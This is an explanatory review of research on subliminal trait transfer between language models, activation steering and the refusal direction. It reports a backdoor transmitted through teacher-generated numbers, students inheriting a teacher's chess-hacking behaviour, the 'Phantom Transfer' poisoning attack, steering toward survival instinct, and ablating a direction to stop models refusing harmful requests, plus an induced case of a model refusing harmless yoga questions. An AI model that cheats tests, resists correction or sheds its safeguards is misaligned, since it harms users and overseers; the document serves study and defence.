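The theorem covers one small training step each for the teacher and the student, while real fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't guarantee that the student's later steps will still move it toward the trait. The theorem also assumes that the student copies the teacher's full output probabilities. In the owl experiment, the student saw only the numbers the teacher picked, which adds noise, and only those that passed the filter. Most importantly, the theorem sets no minimum on the size of the effect.

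Cloud, Le and colleagues also posted *Subliminal Learning* on a forum, where a reader objected that the theorem explains little. The reader found it obvious that a student trained to imitate a teacher would move towards it, but surprising that training on numbers changes answers about owls. The theorem would still hold, the reader argued, if the student moved at a right angle to the owl preference.

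One of the authors replied that even the direction of the effect isn't obvious in advance. The author had asked two leading models of the time, o3 and Claude Opus 4, whether the student in this set-up could end up further from the teacher on other inputs, and both wrongly answered that it could. The author also noted that the proof contains a formula for the amount of transfer, if one can calculate its terms, but conceded that the theorem alone would not have led them to predict their results. This seems right, since the theorem explains why the starting point matters and why the student doesn't move away from the teacher, but only experiments can show whether the effect is large enough to notice.

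One such experiment used a small network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of images. The network had extra outputs that were not used to classify digits. A student network trained to match only these extra outputs, on inputs that were not digits, could then classify digits too. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports that varied random inputs produced substantially more transfer than structured data.

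### What the Nature version added

The paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. According to DAIR.AI's summary, *Subliminal Learning*, the new material included replications on Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, and a version of the digit experiment in which a trait passed between networks with different starting parameters. The 2025 announcement said the effect occurs only between models with the same base, but the *Nature* abstract widens this to "the same (or behaviourally matched) base models". According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the researchers acknowledged that favourite animals and trees are simple traits and that the mechanism remains unclear.

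Later work supports the wider wording. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used Pythia, a family of small open models with versions that differ in their starting parameters or the order of their training data. They counted the students that gave the target animal a higher probability than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
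|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

All four counts are far above chance, so a trait can transfer without a shared starting point. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives a condition under which transfer should occur but doesn't cover other cases. The gain between unrelated models is usually too small to notice, though one student in the third row gained 61 points.

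A different method transfers traits between different models more easily. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), the teacher answers ordinary requests instead of continuing lists of numbers. The team reports that the attack works whichever models are used as teacher and student, and that it survived 11 defences, including one in which another model paraphrased every answer. However, Feng and colleagues note that in follow-up work, human readers and language models could often identify faint traces of the preference in these answers. Phantom transfer may therefore be a greater practical threat than the number lists, but it is weaker evidence that a trait can pass through text unrelated to it.

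### What in the numbers carries the trait?

In *It's Owl in the Numbers* (2025), Zur, Loftus and colleagues suggested that some unrelated tokens are entangled, so that raising the probability of one also raises the probability of the other. This happens because a model's vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens but its internal vectors have only a few thousand entries, so it cannot give each token its own direction. In their example, "owl" is entangled with "087". A teacher model that prefers owls writes "087" slightly more often than it otherwise would, and a student model that learns to write "087" more often also becomes more likely to answer "owl".

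If this is right, mentioning a number in the prompt might be enough to pass on the trait, without any training. Zur and colleagues told Qwen2.5 that it loved the number 23, and the probability that it would name the cat as its favourite animal rose from 1% to 90%. Prompting worked for 12 of 18 animals, whereas the original experiment worked for only 7 of them. They also found that most animals' entangled numbers were unusually common in the lists written by teachers that loved those animals.

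Entanglement can't be the whole explanation. When the team stopped a teacher from choosing any token with a probability below 5%, which should remove most entangled numbers, the success rate for owls fell from 60% but was still about 28%. Simon Schrodi and colleagues later found that traits still transferred when the student trained only on tokens that were not entangled. It is also hard to see how a link between multi-digit numbers and animals would work in Qwen2.5, which splits nearly every number into single digits. In *Was it owl a dream*, an applicant to MATS spent one night looking for the link inside a small Llama model and didn't find it, but calls the result inconclusive.

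Schrodi's team proposed instead that the trait passes through divergence tokens, the rare points in a list where teachers with different favourite animals would write different numbers. An owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving one agree on most of a list, so most of it doesn't show which of them wrote it. When the researchers excluded the divergence tokens from training, the effect disappeared.

The order of the numbers seems to matter more in some models than in others. Tang and colleagues recorded how often each number came first in the teacher's replies, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random in those proportions. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Earlier experiments of this type on chat models had also removed most of the effect.

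In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) changed the animal a model named as its favourite without using a teacher model. They generated uniformly random numbers, estimated how training on each one would affect the model's choice, and left selected numbers out of the training. The useful numbers differed between models, even those built by the same recipe with a different random seed, which fits the weak transfer between unrelated models. This preliminary work came out of a SPAR project.

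In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied what changes inside the student. They measured the original model's average activations under the animal prompt and under a neutral prompt, and took the difference as the teacher's vector. As the student trained on the numbers, its activations shifted in nearly the same direction. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the trait transferred. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of the effect.

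This account also predicts which traits will fail to transfer. Adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs to the original model did not make it name those animals, and students did not pick up those preferences either. Different models represent the same concept with different vectors, which would explain why a Qwen student learns little from another model's numbers. The account is also compatible with divergence tokens, since the student could be learning the vector from them.

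### Is the effect an artifact of LoRA?

In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning depends on LoRA, a method that trains only a small low-rank addition to the weights. They varied the rank in Qwen2.5 and found that transfer was weak at low and high ranks, strongest in between, and absent with full fine-tuning.

They also found that the system prompt matters a great deal. Qwen's default prompt tells the model that it is Qwen, and the original experiments on Qwen used it in both training and testing. The table shows how often students of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned a wolf at three of the ranks. The untrained model mentioned one 8.9% of the time.

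| System prompt in training | System prompt in testing | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen | None | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.7% |
| Qwen | ChatGPT | 18.8% | 19.9% | 15.5% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 97.9% | 95.7% | 17.9% |
| None | None | 19.9% | 16.0% | 11.4% |

A student that had reached 50.4% fell to about 13% when the researchers removed the system prompt. They traced this to the word "Qwen". Switching on the LoRA addition only while the model processed that word recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles, while switching it on everywhere else recovered very little. The student seems to have attached the preference to a word that appeared in every training example. But in the fourth row, telling the model that it was ChatGPT in both training and testing produced wolves almost every time.

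The theorem places no condition on rank and applies to full fine-tuning as much as to LoRA, so it gives no reason to expect the effect only under LoRA. The digit classifier shows that the effect also occurs outside language models, the only kind of model that Nief and colleagues tested. But the theorem allows the effect to be vanishingly small, and a digit classifier is a very simple network, so Nief and colleagues could still have been right about language models.

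The results on closed models don't settle the question. Cloud and colleagues found the effect most consistently in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models. If it uses LoRA, the results are consistent with the June claim, but if it adjusts every weight, they refute it. Nief and colleagues acknowledge that this lack of disclosure limited their study to open-weight models.

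In the autumn, Feng and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University found more direct evidence, tracing the weak transfer at low ranks to the learning rate. In the version of LoRA that both teams used, lower ranks need a higher learning rate, but Nief and colleagues had used the same rate for every rank. When Feng's team tuned the rate separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at the lowest ranks and declined steadily as the rank rose.

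They then varied the amount of data. With 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student trained at rank 1 named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. For high-rank students, training on 10,000 lists 40 times transferred the preference less than training on 25,800 different lists twice. In an earlier post, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, the team linked the benefit of new lists to divergence tokens. Many preferences could explain a few unusual numbers, but only the teacher's real one explains all of them, so each new list narrows the possibilities.

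Feng and colleagues suspect that LoRA is only one of several ways to strengthen the effect. A low rank limits how far training can change the model, and so do penalties on large changes to the weights. When they added such penalties to high-rank students that had barely picked up the preference, the students acquired it. They hypothesise that when a model cannot change much, the single change "likes cats" is easier to learn than thousands of memorised lists. They reported each set-up at the learning rate that gave the most transfer while the student still wrote coherent text, so their figures show how much transfer is possible rather than how much a typical developer would see.

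Tang and colleagues independently found transfer under full fine-tuning in a small Pythia model. They used plain gradient descent, so their result also counts against Blank and colleagues' claim that the effect in language models requires an adaptive optimizer, such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter. Feng's team got transfer with plain gradient descent when they used 100,000 different lists, but not when they used 10,000 repeated ones.

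The title claim of the June paper is therefore wrong as stated. It is still true that, with modest amounts of data, language models pick up these traits far more readily under LoRA than under full fine-tuning. This is only mildly reassuring, because LoRA takes less compute and is widely used.

The finding about system prompts also still stands, because Feng's team tested its students with the same default prompt it had used in training. But the effect is less universal than the first results suggested. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) tried the original method, with a prompted teacher, on four models and found meaningful transfer in only one. They got stronger results by adding a vector to the teacher's activations instead of prompting it.

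### Beyond favourite animals

In the forum discussion, one reader asked whether a student could learn a made-up constant with hundreds of digits that only the teacher knew. The reader guessed not, because fine-tuning on unrelated text might strengthen the student's existing tendencies but would hardly teach it anything new. An author also doubted that a long password would transfer, and added that the team had tried and failed to transmit wealth-seeking behaviour.

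In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a new skill could transfer. Three of them had also co-written the original paper. The team built a tiny neural network with 420 random parameters that turns four whole numbers into four others, a function no language model could have encountered before. They trained a teacher on 50,000 examples of this function, then had it continue lists of words and answer general requests. A filter removed all digits and any words connected with the task from the teacher's output.

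The student learned part of the function. Its predictions accounted for 38% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best straight-line formula. The effect was weaker in two repeats with other random networks. The effect also depended on training the student on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each point. The predictions of a student trained only on the teacher's chosen tokens accounted for none of the variation, although that student learned to answer with four whole numbers, which the untrained model almost never did.

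Ordinary text was enough to improve a skill the student already had. A model that counted letters correctly 27.3% of the time reached 44.1% after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated questions, and 59.8% when both models used LoRA only on their attention layers. A control student trained on the original model's answers to the same questions scored 26.6%.

These skills are hard to explain as the student learning a single vector. The team searched for the best vector to add to one layer of the model. For the random network, the model with this vector matched the student on inputs within the training range but did much worse outside it. For letter counting, it reached only 48.8%. A vector may describe a fondness for owls well, but not everything that can transfer.

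Dubiński and colleagues also tested a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. Their teacher model answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. The student model trained only on numbers the teacher generated, yet it answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with the women's names from the teacher's training, and never on prompts with men's names. A safety test without women's names would have missed the backdoor.

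In the last experiment, the team made a teacher cheat at chess by adding a vector to its activations. The model played against a chess program it could beat only by hacking, for instance by overwriting the position of the pieces. Students trained on this teacher's numbers tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the cheating vector, or with a random one, tried to hack in at most 7.3% of games.

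## Can adding a vector to a model's activations control what it says?

The chess experiment relied on steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations. Researchers can often find such a vector by running the model on two contrasting inputs and subtracting one set of activations from the other. Turner's team at MATS tried this in early 2023 on a network that moves a mouse through a maze, and soon after on GPT-2-XL.

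### The mouse and the cheese

The maze network has 3.5 million parameters. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top right.

The team ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, with the mouse at the starting square both times. They recorded the activations about halfway through the network and subtracted the second set from the first. The resulting "cheese vector" has 32,768 entries. When they subtracted it from the activations at every step, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese. At the square where the routes to the cheese and to the top right split, the median probability of turning towards the cheese fell from 0.81 to 0.03 across 100 mazes.

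At the starting square, this effect is trivial because subtracting the vector restores the activations for a maze without cheese. The same vector still worked after the mouse had moved and the network's input had changed, which is more surprising. Random numbers of similar size only made the mouse's movements less coherent.

Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, suggested that subtracting the cheese vector stops the network from registering cheese at one particular spot. Subtracting it probably did not remove a general liking for cheese, since adding the vector did not make the mouse seek cheese more. Ulisse Mini, Grietzer and colleagues reported a finding that fits this explanation in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). A cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two tiles of its position in the first.

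Turner then looked for a second vector. The first idea, which Turner gave a 30% chance of working, was to compare the model's activations in a maze with an open path to the extreme top-right corner against those in the same maze without that path. Adding the difference drew the mouse to the corner, often in other mazes too. Adding both vectors made the mouse ignore the cheese and go to the corner. At 20 times the normal strength, the mouse no longer behaved coherently. Subtracting the top-right vector did almost nothing, and Turner could not explain why.

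Turner thought the same trick might work on language models. One could find two prompts that differ mainly in how nice they make the model, subtract one prompt's activations from the other's, and add the resulting "niceness vector" whenever the model runs. In March 2023, Turner estimated a 65% chance that this method could quickly change a language model's values.

### Adding love and subtracting hate

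Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) called the language-model version activation addition, and later retitled their paper *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*. The method has five steps:

1. Choose two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and pad the shorter one with spaces until both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the residual stream just before a chosen layer. Call the results *h*₊ and *h*₋.
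3. Subtract *h*₋ from *h*₊.
4. Multiply the difference by a coefficient *c*, which sets the strength.
5. Run the model on the user's prompt as far as the same layer, add the scaled difference to the activations *h* there, and let the remaining layers run as usual.

In symbols, the new activations are

*h′* = *h* + *c*(*h*₊ − *h*₋)

The method involves no training.

Suppose the model had two activations per token instead of 1,600, and its later layers wrote something kind whenever the first number was larger than the second. Let "Love" produce (3, 1) and "Hate" produce (1, 2). The difference is

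(3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1)

With a coefficient of 2, the steering vector is (4, −2). If the prompt "I hate you because" normally produces (0, 3), the model will continue with something unkind. After the addition, the activations are

(0, 3) + (4, −2) = (4, 1)

The first number is now larger than the second, so the model writes something kind. A coefficient of 0.5 would have given (1, 2.5), which is too small a change to make the first number larger.

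Without the added vector, GPT-2-XL continued this prompt with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With the love vector, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Because "Love" and "Hate" are short, the addition directly changes the activations only at the start of the prompt. Attention in later layers then carries the effect to the rest of the text. Adding a vector at the end of the prompt had a stronger effect but made the output ungrammatical.

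A vector for "Anger" minus "Calm" worked at a coefficient of 10, which made it nearly ten times as large as the activations it was added to. The team had expected such a crude change to do more damage. Random vectors of the same size left the text coherent but did not make it angry, so the vector's direction matters as well as its size.

The idea of steering a network by arithmetic predates the work of Turner's team. Researchers had added a vector in image models to make faces smile, and had solved analogies by adding and subtracting the vectors that word2vec, a 2013 system, assigns to words. In 2020, Dathathri and colleagues steered language models by using a separate classifier to adjust the models' activations. In 2022, Subramani and colleagues used gradient descent to search for each steering vector, whereas Turner's team computed each one with a single subtraction.

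Kenneth Li and colleagues independently developed a similar method, inference-time intervention, to make models more truthful. It needs dozens of examples and changes only the parts of the attention step whose activations differ between true and false statements. Turner and colleagues describe this work as parallel to their own and list two later related methods, in-context vectors and representation engineering.

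### The first tests

The team's main example was a vector made by subtracting the model's activations for a blank space from its activations for "weddings". They tried adding it before different layers of GPT-2-XL, gave the model the prompt "I went up to my friend and said", and looked for words such as "bride" and "marriage" in the completions. At the best layer, more than 90% contained such a word, compared with about 2% without the vector.

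The team had picked this prompt because it gave the model a chance to mention weddings. In a broader test, they tried vectors for a range of topics on the neutral prompt "Did you know that" and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the completions were on topic. Most vectors raised the share of on-topic completions by only 5 to 20%, and the "art" vector failed.

To check whether steering the model toward weddings had made it worse at everything else, the team measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Adding the vector cut perplexity by 12.5% on sentences about weddings and left it almost unchanged on other sentences. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence had a similar benefit on wedding sentences but raised perplexity by 13% on the others. Adding the vector is therefore not equivalent to adding the word to the prompt.

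The team also used the love-minus-hate vector to make two newer models less toxic and to change the sentiment of film reviews. The table shows the results. The disfluency score is the perplexity of the text, computed with a separate model, so a higher number means less natural writing.

| Task | Model | Result without vector | Result with vector | Disfluency without vector | Disfluency with vector |
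|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (lower is better) | OPT | 0.134 | 0.112 | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | LLaMA-3 | 0.114 | 0.108 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Turning negative reviews positive | OPT | 44.5% | 56.4% | 9.4 | 21.0 |
| Turning negative reviews positive | LLaMA-3 | 41.7% | 66.9% | 6.1 | 15.2 |
| Turning positive reviews negative | OPT | 17.5% | 43.2% | 9.0 | 24.2 |
| Turning positive reviews negative | LLaMA-3 | 13.8% | 26.8% | 5.8 | 8.6 |

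Toxicity fell by about a sixth in OPT and a twentieth in LLaMA-3. The effect on sentiment was larger, but in most cases the disfluency score at least doubled.

Turner and colleagues claimed the best results to date on reducing toxicity and on turning negative text positive. That claim is less certain than their comparison with unsteered models, because they took the other methods' scores from earlier papers that had generated text with different settings. Their best sentiment score also came from LLaMA-3, a newer model than those used in the earlier papers. On OPT, the older method PREADD turned negative reviews positive more often than theirs did (62.4% of the time versus 56.4%), although its text scored much worse on fluency.

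Some vectors failed altogether. The team spent about an hour looking for one that would make GPT-2-XL speak French and didn't find it. Another, meant to make the model shout after the word "goose", produced gibberish. Three vectors that had worked in GPT-2-XL failed in Llama-1-13B, including the one for anger and one that had made the model say the Eiffel Tower was in Rome. The team also disclosed that they showed the most compelling of three attempts for each demonstration, so the published examples probably look somewhat better than typical results.

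Even the advice to subtract "Hate" is open to question. The team found that adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" did not work well, but a forum reader who compared the two versions blind found that they worked about equally well.

### Averaging over many pairs

A vector from one pair of prompts reflects everything that differs between them, including incidental wording. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) reduced this noise by using hundreds of pairs. Turner was the last author, and the team thanked MATS for its support. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. The ACL version is cited as Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) because Panickssery published there under the name Rimsky.

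Each pair consists of the same multiple-choice question with two different answers. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, and the two versions end in "A" for yes or "B" for no. The researchers recorded the activations at the answer letter, subtracted one version from the other, and averaged over all *N* pairs:

*v* = (1/*N*) Σ [*a*(question, matching answer) − *a*(question, opposite answer)]

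Here *a* stands for the activations at the chosen layer, and the matching answer is the one that shows the behaviour. Both versions contain the same question, so most of the question's content cancels out.

Averaging the differences gives the same result as averaging the activations for all the matching answers, averaging those for all the opposite ones, and subtracting. Researchers call this calculation difference-in-means, and it also works on two sets of texts that do not form pairs. It is the first step in finding both the refusal direction and persona vectors.

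Panickssery and colleagues added the vector at every position after the user's prompt, whereas activation addition had changed only the start of the prompt. They tested seven behaviours in Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had already trained to be helpful and safe. The table gives the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter version assigned to the answer matching the behaviour on 50 new questions. In the last two columns, the model was given a system prompt that asked for the behaviour.

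| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added | Prompt only | Prompt and vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
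| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Adding the vector raised six of the seven behaviours, and it beat the prompt on four. For five behaviours, the prompt and the vector together did better than either alone. Adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the sycophancy score, contrary to the paper's claim of consistent steering. The researchers acknowledged that better prompts might have narrowed the vector's lead.

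Choosing between two letters is a narrow test, so they also had GPT-4 rate the 7-billion-parameter model's free-form answers on a ten-point scale. Adding the vector raised the rating for preferring immediate rewards from 1.65 to 4.38, but the rating for refusal stayed at 4.62. Fine-tuning the model on the same questions had a larger effect than the vector on five of the seven behaviours. Fine-tuning did worse on sycophancy because what the model learned from multiple-choice questions did not carry over to free-form answers.

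The researchers tested whether steering harmed general knowledge using MMLU, a broad exam, with only two options per question. The unsteered model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.63, and the steered versions ranged from 0.57 to 0.65. The researchers considered the effect insignificant. But guessing would score 0.50, so the vector with the worst result, which was meant to reduce hallucination, lowered the model's margin over guessing by almost half.

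### An average can hide failures

All of these scores are averages, and a vector could raise an average while pushing many individual answers the wrong way. Tan, Chanin and colleagues looked for this in Llama 2 7B Chat and a Qwen model in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). They used 40 sets of questions, including several from the earlier study. For each question, they applied the vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured how far the model favoured the matching answer over the opposite one. The slope of the line through these points shows whether the vector works on that question, and a negative slope means it pushes the model towards the opposite answer.

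For several behaviours, the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions. Part of the variation came from the test format. Some vectors worked better when the answer matching the behaviour was labelled "B", and others when it was labelled "A", even though the researchers had balanced the labels in the data that produced the vectors. These vectors apparently captured something about the format as well as the behaviour. The same behaviours tended to be easy or hard to steer in both models. Vectors usually still worked when the researchers changed the system prompt or the user's prompt, but less well on average.

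Rewording the prompts that produce the vector does not seem to make steering reliable. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares seven types of prompt. The vectors from all seven steered the model in the intended direction on average, but often had the opposite effect on individual inputs, and no prompt type was clearly the best.

The results may vary partly because the method adds the same vector regardless of how much of the behaviour is already present, as *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out. Doing this to a model about to refuse and a model about to comply leaves them with different tendencies to refuse. Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues tested three other kinds of steering on up to 36 models in *Steering off Course* and found that the results also varied substantially from one model to another.

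### Steering against prompting

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with fine-tuning and with simply asking the model to include a concept, using 500 concepts and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero, so a response that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the question scores zero.

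The researchers also tested whether each method could detect a concept in a text. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a text containing the concept scores higher than one without it. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | 0.676 | not tested |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
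| ReFT-r1 (a direction found by training) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |

Difference-in-means was among the best methods for detecting a concept, but when used to steer, it scored only about a quarter as high as prompting. It still beat sparse autoencoders, a technique that takes much more compute because it trains a second network to break activations down into thousands of directions. Prompting's score rose from about 0.7 on the smaller Gemma to 1.07 on the larger one, while difference-in-means hardly improved.

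AxBench may understate what difference-in-means can do. GPT-4o mini wrote the texts that contained the concept, while Gemma wrote the contrasting ones in response to other instructions. The difference between the two averages may therefore include a difference in writing style, which closely matched pairs would have cancelled out. The benchmark also tests mostly concrete topics, so it doesn't directly contradict the results on corrigibility or survival instinct. But the gap is too wide for these objections to explain easily.

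Turner reached a similar conclusion at Google DeepMind, in work with Kurzeja. Contrastive activation addition had worked well on Gemini 1.0, but early signs suggested that this success did not carry over to Gemini 1.5. The team switched to BiDPO, which finds the vector by training. On the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, BiDPO raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 16 percentage points. Putting 256 worked examples in the prompt raised it by only 4 points.

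Then Google updated the model. The vector still brought accuracy to 92.6%, but worked examples in the prompt now reached 95%, and LoRA did at least as well. An apparent improvement on a second test came from reversed labels in the data. The team ended the project and described the result as "largely negative". The new model was better at learning from its prompt, while the vector had not become much worse. The team reflected that steering had looked good earlier because the old model was poor at learning from its prompt.

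*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, by Wu, Yu and colleagues, reports a method for training vectors that makes steering competitive with prompting. The steering also keeps working against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its instructions. Steering may therefore have an advantage where users try to override the developer's prompt, but training a vector is more complicated than subtracting one set of activations from another.

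### Which of the early claims still stand?

A vector obtained by subtraction can change what a language model writes, and other teams have confirmed this central finding in several families of models. The finding is also good evidence that models represent some concepts as directions and use those directions when they write. The claim that steering leaves other abilities intact holds only at modest strengths. In AxBench, with every steering method, models followed instructions less well as the researchers increased the strength.

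Turner and colleagues also hoped that steering would bring out abilities that prompts cannot. As evidence, they cited results in which steering beat prompting, but prompting has mostly done better in later comparisons, and its advantage has grown as models have improved. Steering is still useful for adjusting a behaviour by degrees, or in combination with a prompt.

Turner originally conjectured that such vectors could "deeply modify" a model's properties. In 2024, Turner thought the conjecture seemed true and called it "my most successful prediction ever". This is generous, because Turner had acknowledged in 2023 that the method might make only "superficial stylistic edits", and a higher rate of wedding words or "A" answers doesn't rule that out.

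In 2026, researchers use steering largely as an experimental tool. Unlike a prompt, which the model must interpret, a vector directly changes one part of the model's internal state, so researchers can test whether that part causes a behaviour. Blank and colleagues used this to trace how a preference for an animal passes from teacher to student. Steering can also give a model a known fault to study, as in the chess experiment. It is harder to use in everyday products. Even while their Gemini results looked promising, Turner and Kurzeja found that the vectors harmed the model's written reasoning on MMLU, and concluded that a product would need to apply them only to selected inputs.

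Future models may also learn to resist the technique, according to *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*. The post compares this possibility to models' awareness of being tested, which went from a curiosity to a serious problem for developers in about a year and a half. It calls for better experiments on larger models.

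## Is refusal controlled by a single direction inside a model?

Early attempts to steer refusal had little success, and the vector that Panickssery's team built for Llama 2 did not change the model's free-form answers. Arditi and colleagues later succeeded with 13 open-weight chat models, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a single direction that they call both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Erasing it largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. The models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3), whose developers had used two kinds of safety training.

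### From two sets of requests to one direction

The team ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. A chat template puts a few tokens between the request and the model's reply. The researchers recorded the activations at these tokens, where the model has the whole request available. At each layer and each of these tokens, they calculated the difference-in-means *r* between the harmful and harmless requests.

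This gave them many candidate directions. They tested each one on 32 more harmful and 32 more harmless requests, and kept the one that best controlled refusal while changing the model's other behaviour least. They therefore showed that at least one candidate works, but not that harmful and harmless requests differ in only one way inside the model. They call the paper "more of an existence proof" than a study of how best to find the direction.

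### Erasing the direction and adding it

A difference between two averages doesn't necessarily cause refusal. Harmful requests might, for example, mention weapons more often, and the direction might reflect only that. To test whether the direction affects refusal, the team changed the activations and observed what the model did.

To erase a direction, they used directional ablation, which is a projection. Let *r̂* be the direction scaled to length 1, and let *x* be the activations at some point in the model. The inner product *r̂* · *x* measures how much of the direction *x* contains, and ablation subtracts exactly that much:

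*x′* = *x* − (*r̂* · *x*) *r̂*

Suppose a model has two activations per token, and the direction (0.6, 0.8) stands for formal writing. If a sentence produces (2, 1), the inner product is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so the ablated activations are

(2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The inner product of this result with (0.6, 0.8) is zero, so no formality is left. Ablation doesn't change the component at a right angle to the direction. A less formal sentence that produces (−1, 2) has an inner product of 1, so ablation subtracts half as much from it. Steering by subtraction would have subtracted the same amount for both sentences.

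The researchers ablated the refusal direction throughout each model and gave it 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set. The models had refused nearly all of these requests before ablation, but afterward refusals fell sharply and the models produced unsafe answers. The researchers searched the answers for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and also checked each one with a separate safety classifier, because the phrase search alone would have counted gibberish as a success.

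For the opposite test, they added *r* to the activations at one layer while the models answered 100 harmless requests. The models began to refuse these too. Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

The ablation test supports the claim that the direction is necessary for refusal, and the addition test supports the claim that it is sufficient. But in Llama 2, at least, something other than this direction can still produce a refusal. On another set of 159 harmful requests, the edited Llama 2 70B complied with 62.9% when it had no system prompt, but with only 4.4% when it had Meta's default prompt, which contains safety guidelines. For Qwen 72B, the default prompt made almost no difference. The team's further analysis suggests that the wording of the two prompts doesn't fully explain this difference between the models,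 and that the model families may respond differently to system prompts in general.

### What else changed?

Ablation would be a poor test if it damaged the model's general abilities. The table shows how four benchmark scores changed, in percentage points, for the largest model in each family.

| Model | MMLU (general knowledge) | ARC (science questions) | GSM8K (maths problems) | TruthfulQA (misconceptions) |
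|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

Scores in the first three columns rose or fell slightly, while TruthfulQA scores fell consistently. Arditi and colleagues think a change on TruthfulQA makes intuitive sense because its questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to what models learn to refuse. Later work suggests that part of the loss came from how they calculated the direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) used gradient descent to search for a direction, penalising any change in the model's answers to harmless requests. In seven models, erasing this direction instead of the difference-in-means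 one reduced the TruthfulQA loss by 40% on average, but some loss remained in every model.

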